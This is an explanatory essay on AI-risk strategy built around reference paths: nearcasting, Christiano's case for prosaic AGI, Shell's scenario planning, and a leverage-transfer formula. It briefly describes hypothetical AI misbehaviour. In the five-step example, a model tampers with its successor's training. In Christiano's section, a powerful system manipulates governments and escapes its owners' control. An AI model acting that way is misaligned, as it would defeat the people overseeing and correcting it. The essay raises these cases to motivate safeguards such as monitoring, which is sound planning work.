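# Planning for AI risk from one plausible development path

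## What it means to plan from one assumed path

People who plan for the risks of advanced AI must choose measures before they know how the technology will develop. A government deciding which rules to write, or a charity deciding which research to fund, has to guess, for example, how soon AI systems will do most research themselves and how many companies will have such systems when they do. One approach is to pick one plausible course of events, plan for it in detail, and then check how much of the plan would still work if events went differently.

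Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes on AI strategy, described the difficulty behind this approach in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He contrasted two frames. People who take the "caution" frame fear that developers will build powerful AI too hastily, so they want rival powers to cooperate and investors to hold back. People who take the "competition" frame care most about who builds it first, so they want to speed up the countries or companies they trust. Funding a well-meaning AI company in a democracy helps if the competition frame is right, but does harm if the caution frame is right, because it adds another competitor to the race. Karnofsky took both frames seriously and could not say which mattered more.

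Waiting for the dispute over AI risk to end is a poor plan. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers at nearly every point in between. Debate does not reliably narrow such gaps. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, points to a tournament in which experts and forecasters with strong records debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months and failed to converge. Karnofsky did name some work that looks worthwhile on any view of the risk, such as technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. But these categories are too general for a company to work out how long to test a model before its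 own staff may use it. An answer that specific requires assuming specific circumstances.

### Forecasts, scenarios and reference paths

A *development path* is a sequence of technical and social steps by which AI might become much more capable. Most of the paths that worry planners lead to *transformative AI*, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating research.

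A *forecast* states what will happen or how likely it is, and can be checked against later events. In 2021, for example, Karnofsky forecast a chance of more than 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A *scenario* is a coherent description of one possible future, written for planning, and its writer need not believe it will happen. The economist Antonin Korinek, for instance, wrote three: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about twenty years, and AGI in about five. AGI here means, roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. At most one of Korinek's scenarios can come true, which would be a flaw only if they were forecasts.

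A *reference path* is the one development path a planner assumes to begin designing measures. Karnofsky's "nearcasting" starts from one. Stein-Perlman (2023) explains in *Framing AI strategy* that a nearcaster answers strategic questions by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, perhaps soon and by methods that AI companies already use. A nearcaster can make that assumption even if they expect transformative AI to arrive later.

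A path is *plausible* if it is consistent with what is known and its probability is not negligible, even if it is far from the most likely. At the start of 2026, the arrival of AGI within a few years was plausible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, noted that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the foremost AI companies, expected it in one to four years. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The early date deserves some preparation even if a planner hasn't settled who is right. But the standard for plausibility should not be too loose. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell, at first told the team to consider any scenario that logic could not rule out, but he gave up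 the rule because it let in too many, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013).

*Deep uncertainty* makes all this necessary. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a condition in which experts or interested parties do not know or cannot agree on the model of how the system works, the probabilities, and the value of the outcomes. All three apply to AI, since researchers disagree about how hard alignment is, how likely a disaster is, and whether losing the lead to an authoritarian state would be worse than a hasty launch. Better information might not settle these disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

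### The method in five steps

Stein-Perlman breaks nearcasting into a short list of questions, and the wider method can be broken down in much the same way. An invented example illustrates the wider method.

1. *Assume a path.* The planner supposes that within three years AI systems do most of the research at one company, and that a rival is six months behind.
2. *Trace what goes wrong.* With a rival that close, managers cut short the tests on each new model. The AI systems write code faster than the staff can read it, so a model with unwanted aims could tamper with the training of its successor before anyone noticed.
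3. *Design countermeasures.* The company monitors everything its AI systems do internally. The two rivals also agree on a minimum period of testing before a new model may join in research.
4. *Test them on other paths.* Suppose that progress takes twenty years and that a dozen companies in five countries end up level. The monitoring is still worth having, but a pact between two of the twelve achieves little. *Transfer* is the share of a measure's value that survives such a change of path, and here the monitoring transfers well and the pact badly.
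5. *Revise.* The planner redrafts the pact so that other companies can join, and writes down which events would show that the assumed path is not the one unfolding.

Planners who began at the fourth step, considering many paths from the outset, would have nothing yet to test, though this may seem the more prudent approach. In the 1960s Herman Kahn, the American strategist who did much to invent scenario planning, described a related problem in Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. He observed that analysts who keep to abstractions examine no details, because no particular set seems especially worth examining. Kahn thought that closely studying even a few arbitrarily chosen cases could help a great deal.

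### Why the exact path will probably not happen

A reference path detailed enough to plan from is almost bound to be improbable, and the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a path has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole path is the product:

P(all ten) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 10, given steps 1 to 9) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

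If a path has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole path has about an 11% chance of coming true. This holds even if the steps are not independent, because each probability already accounts for the earlier steps. At 90% a step, the total is still only 35%, and the steps must average above 93% for the path to be more likely than not. Adding a detail can never make the path more likely, though psychologists have found that a vivid detail often makes a story seem more likely.

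Probability must also be spread thinly because there are so many alternatives. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that characterized AI futures by 14 features, such as the speed of development and the region in the lead, with 47 possible values in total. These combine into 15,116,544 distinct scenarios. Many of the combinations make no sense and the rest are not equally likely, but no single scenario can have much of the total probability.

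Ordinary expectations are open to the same objection, because they too can depend on a detailed path, even if nobody has written it down. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls how Shell's planners in 1972 wrote out what would have to happen for oil to keep flowing as most managers assumed it would. The exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that the forecast demand required. If the provinces were independent, three would all succeed less than 3% of the time, and five about once in four hundred. Producing countries would also have to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and there would be no spare capacity for a war or an accident. The planners named this the "three-miracles" scenario.

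The method is still useful because a plan seldom depends on the whole story. If a countermeasure is useful whenever the first three of the ten steps occur, the chance that those steps make it useful is 0.8³, or about 51%, and other routes to the same situation would add to that. The exact story belongs to a larger group of futures that share its important features, and the group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. In the hypothetical case above, internal monitoring matters whenever AI systems do much of a company's research, whether that happens in three years or eight and whether the company has one rival or ten.

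One family of Shell's 1972 scenarios had oil supply breaking down in 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, after an embargo. The planners got the kind of event right but its date and trigger wrong. Kahn had written that such mistakes in particulars may be of secondary importance for some purposes. But a two-year error is serious for projects as slow as a new oil facility, which Wack says typically takes five years to bring into service.

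Anyone can cheat by widening the family of paths after the event to include whatever happened. Shell's claim holds up because its planners had separated the scenarios with a supply crisis from those without one in September 1972, a year before the embargo. A family can also be too wide beforehand. "Something goes badly wrong with AI" is far more likely than any particular path, but planners can't work out from it what to build. They have to fix the features on which the countermeasures depend and let the others vary.

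### Three ways to plan

The most familiar way to plan from one assumed path is to forecast the most likely future as well as possible and choose whatever does best if that forecast comes true. This works very well when conditions are stable. Walker (2011), in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, describes a project for the New York fire department that used alarm records from 1967 to 1969 to predict the share of alarms at each Bronx street alarm box that would be structural fires. The prediction was under 0.5% for one box and almost 32% for another about three blocks away. In 1970 the two boxes had about the same number of alarms, but the first had no structural fires and the second had 25. The department began sending fewer units to boxes where structural fires were unlikely. Walker adds that the policy would have worked badly if the pattern of alarms had changed from year to year.

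Expectations about AI change from year to year. Sarma and colleagues report that between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their median date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. A strategy timed to the 2022 forecasts would have been more than a decade late by the 2023 forecasts.

Planning from one reference path lets the planner work in more depth, asking what a particular company would do in a particular month and with what information. The planner doesn't claim that the path is the most likely future, and may even choose an unlikely one if preparing for it would do enough good. The danger is that the plan will fit only the assumed path.

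The third approach is to plan across a set of scenarios, looking for a *robust plan*, one that does acceptably well on many paths even if it isn't the best on any of them. Convergence Analysis recommends this for AI. Its example combines Korinek's three timelines with three degrees of difficulty in making AI safe, which the AI company Anthropic has used in its own planning, to give nine scenarios. Considering the features together matters because an early arrival of AGI might be welcome if alignment is easy and dreadful if it is hard. But the number of scenarios grows quickly as features are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would hold up under different kinds of AI development, chose features that allowed 486 combinations and ended up assessing the law against the features more or less one at a time.

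Planning for several scenarios also leaves less room to develop each one in depth. At Shell's French company, Wack found that working out four scenarios as fully as a normal plan would almost quadruple the work. Readers can also take in only so many scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers recount that Shell began with sets of six or seven and had come down to three by the mid-1970s, but with three, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess. From 1989, Shell usually used two.

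Walker's more basic objection is that nobody can know what share of the possible futures a set of scenarios covers. He also warns that when results vary widely across the set, policymakers often conclude that they lack the information to decide, and do nothing. This is the same predicament as Karnofsky's, and it is the best argument for working from one definite path. But the objection about coverage applies even more strongly to a single path. The two approaches work better together, with planners drawing measures from the reference path and testing them against the other scenarios.

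### From prediction to adaptation

Scenario planning grew out of discontent with forecasts. SRI's *Scenario planning* repeats the usual account, which traces the practice to Kahn at RAND during the Cold War. Kahn used scenarios to think about how wars might start, spread and end, because there were few historical cases to study. He insisted that a scenario was not a tool for prediction and warned planners against considering only the most probable behavior. Wilkinson and Kupers add that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a similar practice in France at the same time but were more interested in what ought to happen.

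Shell took up the idea around 1970. In 1965 the company had introduced a computerized system for planning six years ahead and had also asked one employee, Ted Newland, to think about the future. Newland and Wack, who knew both the American and the French work, avoided probabilities and recommendations and asked that scenarios be plausible. By 1973 Shell was recommending their method throughout the group and phasing out the computerized system.

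That system was an example of what Lempert and Miro, in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, call "predict-then-act" planning, in which the planner predicts future conditions and picks the best decision for them. They consider this approach sound when uncertainties are small but liable to break down when they are deep. Walker calls the alternative "monitor and adapt" and compares it to a long sea voyage. The destination stays fixed, but the captain expects to change course for storms and plans some of the changes before leaving port. An airport might build a new runway while preparing to move cargo flights elsewhere if demand passes a stated level. Demand is then a *signpost*, an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that shows which path is unfolding or triggers a change of plan. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for systems that can complete software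 projects of several weeks on their own, and for AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long wait.

Planning from a reference path can belong to either style. A planner who stops at the third step, after designing countermeasures but before testing anything, has predicted and then acted, and the prediction may not even be the most likely one available. By completing the fourth and fifth steps, the planner can assume a path without having to believe in it.

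## Why an unlikely path can be the right place to start

A planner who doesn't believe AI will follow the assumed path needs a reason to choose it over a likelier one. In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano gave such a reason to alignment researchers deciding which kind of future AI to study. He wanted them to concentrate on a kind that might never exist, claiming only that its probability was above 10%.

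### Christiano's case for prosaic AGI

*Prosaic* AGI is AGI that developers build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, by giving known learning methods more data and computing power. In 2016 the obvious candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a higher score. The method needs a score that a computer can easily calculate, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into one. Christiano imagined shareholders using such a system to run a company for profit. The law and the shareholders' control of its hardware would keep a weak system in check, but a much stronger one could manipulate governments and escape the control of both its owners and the police. Developers could agree to handicap their systems, but each would gain by cheating, and a few cheats might quickly overtake everyone else.

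This explains why prosaic AGI would be dangerous. Christiano needed four more premises to show that researchers should work on that danger years before anyone could build prosaic AGI.

The first reason is that the path has a reasonable chance of occurring. Christiano had found no convincing argument against it. For thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of how to think. Someone pressed in 1990 to write down a concrete way that AGI might work could easily have given such learning algorithms a 10–20% chance.

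The work also had to be nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once the systems existed. By definition, prosaic AGI involves no great discovery that researchers would have to wait for. Building it would settle many details, such as the network's design and the training tricks, but the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on them. Christiano granted that having the system might make researchers several times more efficient, but it wouldn't show them how to proceed if they had no idea beforehand.

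A third premise is that even if developers discover something new, their AGI will probably still use many of the same techniques, so researchers will have to deal with the problems those techniques cause. Christiano thought that working with a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone certain that at least one big change in thinking was still to come.

The last premise is about when AI arrives. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. Early arrival would also make prosaic AGI more likely, since it would leave less time for new ideas.

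A strong premise can make up for a weak one. Very roughly, a path with a 10% chance of happening deserves as much attention as one that is sure to happen if each hour of work would be worth ten times as much when the path occurs. Anything that carries over to other kinds of AGI is a bonus. Tractability is the exception, because if nobody could make progress before the systems existed, the work would be wasted however likely the path was. Christiano also considered that alignment might be so easy that early work is unnecessary. In that case, researchers should be able to find a solution quickly and move on, so little would be lost.

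### How much missing details can cost

Some unknown detail might still matter a great deal. Suppose there are several possible designs for AGI, each needing a completely different solution, and the most likely one has probability *p*. Christiano observed that even then, knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*.

The bound follows from comparing two researchers with the same number of hours. One knows which design is coming, works only on that, and produces something worth V. The other doesn't know and spends every hour on the likeliest design. With probability *p* this is the right one and the result is again worth V, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The second researcher's expected result is therefore worth *p*V, and the advantage of knowing is

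V ÷ *p*V = 1/*p*

If the most likely design has a 50% chance of being built, knowing in advance which design will be built at most doubles the expected value of the work. If the chance is 25%, knowing this at most quadruples the value. The advantage may be smaller, because a researcher without that knowledge might do better than working only on the most likely design, either by splitting their time among designs or by finding work that helps with several.

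The bound holds only on average. A researcher who backs a design with a 25% chance still has a 75% chance of ending up with nothing. The bound is also weak when there are many possibilities. Christiano expected the critical details to be large-scale choices of architecture, of which there are few, but an entire scenario combines many features. The study by Kilian and colleagues has 14 features and some 15 million combinations, and even the most likely combination might be so improbable that 1/*p* would be in the thousands. A planner can use the bound only after narrowing the question to the few features that a countermeasure depends on.

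The list of possibilities must also include the right one. Prosaic AGI meets this condition by definition, but rivalry between governments doesn't, so a plan that depends on how governments behave can fail for reasons nobody had considered.

### What became of the 2016 guess

Developers have largely followed the prosaic path. Large language models grew out of known learning methods, with far more data and computation. The network design these models use, the transformer, was new in 2017, a year after Christiano wrote. It was a better way to build a learning system, but it did little to explain how intelligence works.

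Four scholars at the University of California San Diego now think the result is AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models qualify by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the university that these standards require strong performance across many domains, but not perfection, a body or a humanlike way of thinking. One of the four, Leon Bergen, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful," which is very close to what Christiano meant by prosaic. Gary Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence. The two sides disagree about what to call the systems, but both are discussing systems that came from known methods, which is the part of the guess that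 mattered for alignment research.

Christiano also thought there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years. If Chen and colleagues are right that it already exists, it took a little over nine years.

The guess was less accurate about training. Christiano thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train a prosaic system to superhuman ability, but language models first learn from human writing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that this may make current methods unusually safe. A model trained on so much human writing understands human values well, and developers can more easily train it to act on them than they could a system that had only learned to win strategy games. An alignment plan written in 2016 for pure reinforcement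 learning would have needed revision.

Some researchers also dispute how reinforcement learning works. In a comment on Christiano's post, a researcher writing as TurnTrout objected that reward shapes how a system thinks and isn't necessarily what it pursues. Christiano agreed that training need not produce a system that pursues reward, but replied that this fell far short of knowing which rewards would produce a system that carries out human wishes.

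One outcome can't show that 10% was the right figure in 2016, and people remember an unlikely path that came true more easily than the many that didn't. But the outcome does show that researchers who prepared for prosaic AGI were preparing for the systems that developers went on to build, even though the case for that work had never required the path to be likely.

### Karnofsky's reasons for starting near the present

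Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to strategy as a whole in his nearcasting, although he expects the real transition to be less sudden than a nearcast implies. He hoped the method would have three benefits, but called them all speculative.

Nearcasting gives planners a starting point for comparison. Once they have decided what would be best if transformative AI were about to arrive, they can ask how the world is likely to change before it does, and which of their conclusions would change as a result. Nearcasting also directs attention to the scenarios with the highest stakes. If transformative AI comes very soon, the world is most likely to resemble today's, as nearcasting assumes, and people will have the least time to react. Few people will have prepared, so those who have may make an unusually large difference.

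Karnofsky also hoped that planners would learn by repeating the exercise. Every few years, they could ask what to do if transformative AI were about to arrive, and compare their answers as the world changes. This might teach them more than continually refining a best guess about a world thirty years away.

The last of these benefits is the most doubtful, and a reader of Karnofsky's proposal objected to the name. "Nearcasting" is modeled on "nowcasting", which means estimating present conditions or what would happen if an event took place today. Meteorologists and election forecasters earned trust in nowcasts through a record of success and frequent feedback. Nearcasters have no such record, because nobody can observe what would have happened if transformative AI had arrived in 2022. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, as a more honest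 name.

Karnofsky had already conceded that the feedback would not be good, only better than the alternatives in a field with hardly any. Repeated planning can show which recommendations stay the same as circumstances change. But a recommendation can stay the same through every revision and still be wrong if it depends on a mistake the planners make each time.

Karnofsky's main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Good work in the natural sciences would deserve far more trust than a nearcast, and any nearcast would probably look silly in some respects afterward. Karnofsky still thought the evidence against such reasoning was weak. Many past futurists, for instance, never gave probabilities for their predictions, which good forecasters now do. How far a planner can trust a nearcast depends largely on which of its features the plan relies on. Climatologists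 can predict that average temperatures will rise over several decades, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now.

### Putting a value on work for one path

Christiano and Karnofsky both weigh a path's probability against how much preparation for it would achieve. This second quantity is a path's *leverage*, or how much a unit of preparation done now changes the outcome if the path occurs. Together with transfer, it gives a formula for the value of work designed for path *a*:

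value(*a*) = sum over all paths *s* of p(*s*) × leverage(*s*) × transfer(*a*, *s*)

For each path that might occur, the planner multiplies its probability, its leverage and the share of the work's value that is kept on that path, then adds up the results. For example, paths A, B and C might have probabilities of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. Path A comes early and has a leverage of 10, while B and C each have a leverage of 1. Work designed for A keeps all its value if A occurs, 40% if B occurs and 10% if C occurs. Work designed for B keeps 40% of its value if A occurs, all of it if B occurs and 20% if C occurs.

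| Path that occurs | Contribution to work for A | Contribution to work for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 × 10 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.15 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| B | 0.50 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.50 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.35 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.035 | 0.35 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.07 |
| Total | 1.735 | 1.17 |

Work for A is worth almost 50% more than work for B, even though B is more than three times as likely. More than half the value of work for B comes from the chance that A occurs.

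The planner can now calculate how wrong the numbers would have to be to change the decision. If A's leverage is *L*, work for A scores 0.15*L* + 0.235 and work for B scores 0.06*L* + 0.57, so work for B is better when *L* is below about 3.7. With the leverage kept at 10, A's probability could fall to about 6% before work for B became better, provided the probabilities of B and C stayed in the same proportion to each other. Work for B would also score higher if it kept more than about 78% of its value on path A.

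Transfer can be negative, because some measures do harm on the wrong path. Funding another AI company might be one of them. With the numbers above, work for A would still be the better choice unless the harm it did on path B exceeded about 73% of the good that work for B does there. But the formula uses only averages, and a planner may reasonably refuse a small chance of doing great harm.

The scores apply to the next hour of work, not to a whole budget. As more people prepare for A, the easiest tasks run out, A's leverage falls, and eventually the next hour is better spent on B.

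### Where the leverage figures come from

The example assumes a leverage of 10 for path A, and the whole result depends on it. Christiano based the same figure on simple rules of thumb about diminishing returns. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) had turned the argument into an explicit model a year earlier.

The model compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount. The value of one more hour is then inversely proportional to the total. If one problem will receive ten times as much work before its deadline as another, an hour added today improves its chance of being solved by a tenth as much.

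Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the numbers. Their median estimates made early AI 0.22 times as likely as late AI and present work 1.5 times as well aimed at it, and gave the late problem ten times as much total work. Multiplying these gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so an hour for early AI was worth about three times as much as an hour for late AI. But this leaves out the possibility that work attracts more work. In a second model, each contribution raises all future effort in proportion. The medians then favored late AI, with an hour for it worth about half as much again as an hour for early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought that the truth probably lay somewhere between the two models.

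The researchers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Their estimates of the late problem's advantage in total work ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Multiplying the lowest answers to each question in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153, so the model could support almost any policy. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither type of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that planners might be neglecting early AI.

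One reason people neglect unlikely paths is social. Someone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance will almost always appear to have wasted the effort, and in hindsight even the 1% estimate may look foolish. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this deters people from such paths more than a liking for near and concrete problems attracts them.

More recent estimates are no firmer. *Timelines to what?* (2026) considers whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy or go straight to work. It uses a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On these figures, the degree is worth taking. The post then gives the first period a leverage of 3, the middle two 1 and the last 1/3. This changes the shares to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and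 the degree is no longer worth taking. The multipliers come from a crude reuse of answers to a slightly different survey question, and the post describes them as quite possibly "totally wrong."

Forethought doubts that early arrival has higher leverage. The usual argument is that few people will have prepared and the risk of an AI takeover will be higher. But a later date gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Two Forethought researchers estimated how good the future would be, assuming no takeover, if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their absolute figures differed by a factor of about three to five, but both researchers rated 2035 highest, roughly 30–50% above 2027. On those numbers, someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce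 the risk of takeover by 30–50% more than they could for 2035.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. 2035 looks better for funders, because their money is hard to spend well in a hurry. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should probably plan for even later dates. Forethought warns that the people who ranked these dates might have ranked them differently on another day.

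So a path's leverage depends on who is planning, what they have to offer and what they hope to achieve. A company and a charity can agree on every probability and still be right to start from different paths. Transfer is equally uncertain, and researchers have put even fewer numbers on it. Forethought points out that work for early AI builds a community of researchers who could turn to other problems if AI came later. By contrast, work that needs decades to produce results can't help if AI arrives in three years. If work for early AI often transfers better than work for later AI, that favors starting from the early path even when its leverage is only slightly higher.

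### Leaving questions for later

Even a planner who has chosen the right path may be working on it too soon. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends ten years making AI safer may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that doing specific research immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later. Recruiting people or correcting a field's direction, by contrast, might be worth ten times as much if done early.

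This discount is compatible with Christiano's bound. Under the bound, not knowing the details could cause a tenfold loss only if the most likely possibility had a probability of 10% or less. But Ord was also counting losses that the bound doesn't cover, such as duplicated effort and the lack of tools that later researchers will have.

The advice also assumed that AI was a long way off. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2040. Cotton-Barratt replied, in effect, that we shouldn't plan around the median, because many people will be able to prepare for AI that comes late, but only those working now can prepare for AI that comes early. Ord also allowed for some early research, since adding more people at the end can't speed up a long chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before.

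Today the case for delay rests on AI itself. Some strategists expect that AI systems will before long do a hundred times as much strategic research as people do now, and would leave to them any question that can wait. If returns are logarithmic, an hour spent now on such a question loses about 99% of its value. The help may not arrive in time, however. AI systems might become good at engineering well before they are good at strategy, or one company might keep the best systems to itself. If the chance of timely help is 50%, an hour today keeps about half its value:

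0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5

At a 90% chance, the project keeps about 11% of its value. Halving a project's value should often leave the decision unchanged, because the best project of one kind is quite often more than twice as good as the best of another. A cut to 11% should usually change the decision.

A reference path helps planners judge which questions can wait, because it puts events in order. The two rival companies in the earlier example have to agree on a minimum testing period before their AI systems do most of the research, so they can't leave the terms to those systems. They could wait and let the systems work out how to share the wealth that follows.

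Unfinished work may also keep some of its value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even if a research program is far from complete, people can hand it to capable AI systems when these arrive. Without such programs, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgment about what to study. This matters most for alignment, where that judgment is part of what people need to check.

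### When the assumed path has no solution

Planners might also choose a path on which nothing they could design would work. Christiano faced this objection from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Some of them believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought the most likely way to build a safe system was to understand intelligence much more deeply first, and that humanity would be in deep trouble if developers reached AGI without that understanding.

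Christiano answered that nobody should be confident that the problem had no solution. Showing this would require ruling out every possible attempt, and no argument for infeasibility came close to doing so. Researchers who tried and failed might also learn why the problem was so hard. If it was impossible, that would be extremely important to know, because developers could not hope to catch up on alignment after building AGI and the world would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. AI researchers would probably need strong evidence of the impossibility before they seriously considered another approach to AI or that kind of coordination.

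This is a good reason for a research field to study the path, but a weaker one for a company with a launch date. Years of failed attempts are far from proof, and rivals can always say that the next idea will work. A planner who takes the MIRI view seriously should therefore design some measures that don't depend on solving alignment, such as agreements to delay the most dangerous systems.

Assuming a luckier path to avoid the difficulty would be worse. If the reference path looks hopeless, a planner may be tempted to assume that alignment turns out to be easy and that every rival agrees to wait. If the first has a 20% chance, and the second has a 20% chance given the first, the plan is for a scenario with a 4% chance of happening. An unlikely path can be worth planning for if its leverage is high enough to make up for the odds, but wanting a solution doesn't increase that leverage.

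## How planners choose a path and state its assumptions

Planners rarely have good figures for a path's probability, leverage and transfer, so they choose a reference path by rougher tests. They then have to write down exactly what they are assuming so that people can check and revise it.

### Choosing the path

Sarma and colleagues take their tests for choosing a scenario from defense planners, who look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and require preparation. Defense planners may disagree about how likely a conflict over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one anyway. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat the early arrival of AGI the same way. Tools built for a hard scenario often work in an easier one. Without such tests, planners tend to settle on a comfortable future that seems probable.

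Karnofsky also wanted a path that is easy to picture. A company deciding whether to deploy one very powerful AI system is much easier to think about than a company deciding, for the twentieth time in a year, whether to release a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the last. He proposed to study the simple case and generalize from it.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AGI from doing severe harm, which stays close to methods already in use. They argue that an effective safety strategy requires a basic model of how developers will build AI, and they see no comparably promising alternative to current methods. They therefore work on dangers when they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise, and defer more speculative ones until there is more evidence.

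These tests often favor different paths. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in general, might have the most serious consequences, but Shah and colleagues defer it because nobody can yet describe its capabilities. A scenario with a single dramatic decision is easy to picture partly because it omits the many smaller decisions a real company would make, but that omission also makes it less likely. A planner who always prefers the more demanding scenario will end up with an extreme one. Sarma and colleagues warn that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any spending on precautions. The drawbacks of those precautions, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, are harder to see.

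The tests should carry different weights. A path must be plausible to be considered at all. Among plausible paths, the size of the consequences and the need for preparation should count most, because they are rough proxies for leverage. How easily a planner can picture a path depends on the planner's imagination, so it should only break ties. Closeness to current methods matters most to planners who must act soon. A company protecting its next model needs measures that fit its existing systems, while a charity funding ten years of research can consider other kinds of AI.

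### Karnofsky's company a year from transformative AI

Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast shares many of its assumptions with an analysis of AI takeover by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

- The story follows one AI developer, which Karnofsky calls Magma.
- Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can build transformative AI soon, perhaps within a year. They haven't already built it without noticing.
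- Magma trains its AI with human feedback on diverse tasks. Put simply, people give the system a thumbs up or a thumbs down for what it does, and it becomes very good at earning approval across a wide range of work.
- Magma can deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe system in the meantime. Either Magma has a large advantage in money, algorithms or talent, or its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is.
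- The rest of the world has changed little. Researchers may have improved on the transformer, but AI systems still learn by trial and error, and nobody can say much about what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses. It can't yet fully automate research, push economic growth above 30% a year or give anyone a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

Magma has a real choice because it can delay deployment for a limited time. Its caution would achieve little if any delay let a reckless competitor deploy first, and it would never have to weigh safety against speed if it could wait forever. The time limit also restricts what a planner can propose, since a three-year safety test is no use to a company that can wait two years at most.

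The nearcast is more precise about what AI can do than about how people use it. Karnofsky generally trusts predictions about what a technology will make possible at a given price more than predictions about which products will catch on. The adoption of self-driving cars, for example, depends heavily on regulation and the economy as well as the technology.

The nearcast assumes that transformative AI is a year away and that the world still looks much like today's, which together imply a very fast transition. Karnofsky considered this a key way in which reality would probably differ. He expected a faster transition than the vast majority of people imagine, but not quite this fast. He kept the assumption because a sudden change is easier to picture, and because preparation may matter most if AI arrives early, in which case takeoff would probably also be faster.

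A planner who uses the nearcast should therefore be wary of any measure that depends on capabilities arriving suddenly. For instance, a one-time review before Magma deploys its decisive system makes sense if there is such a system, but if capabilities grow over twenty releases, no single release may look important enough to trigger the review.

Karnofsky also warned readers that he wrote in the present tense with few caveats, so "the alignment problem is difficult" means that it is difficult in the scenario. A reader who forgets this could mistake an assumption for a finding.

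### Google DeepMind's background assumptions

Shah and colleagues state general assumptions about how AI will develop, rather than telling a story about one company, and explain what each assumption means for their plan. To make the level of capability specific, they picture a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

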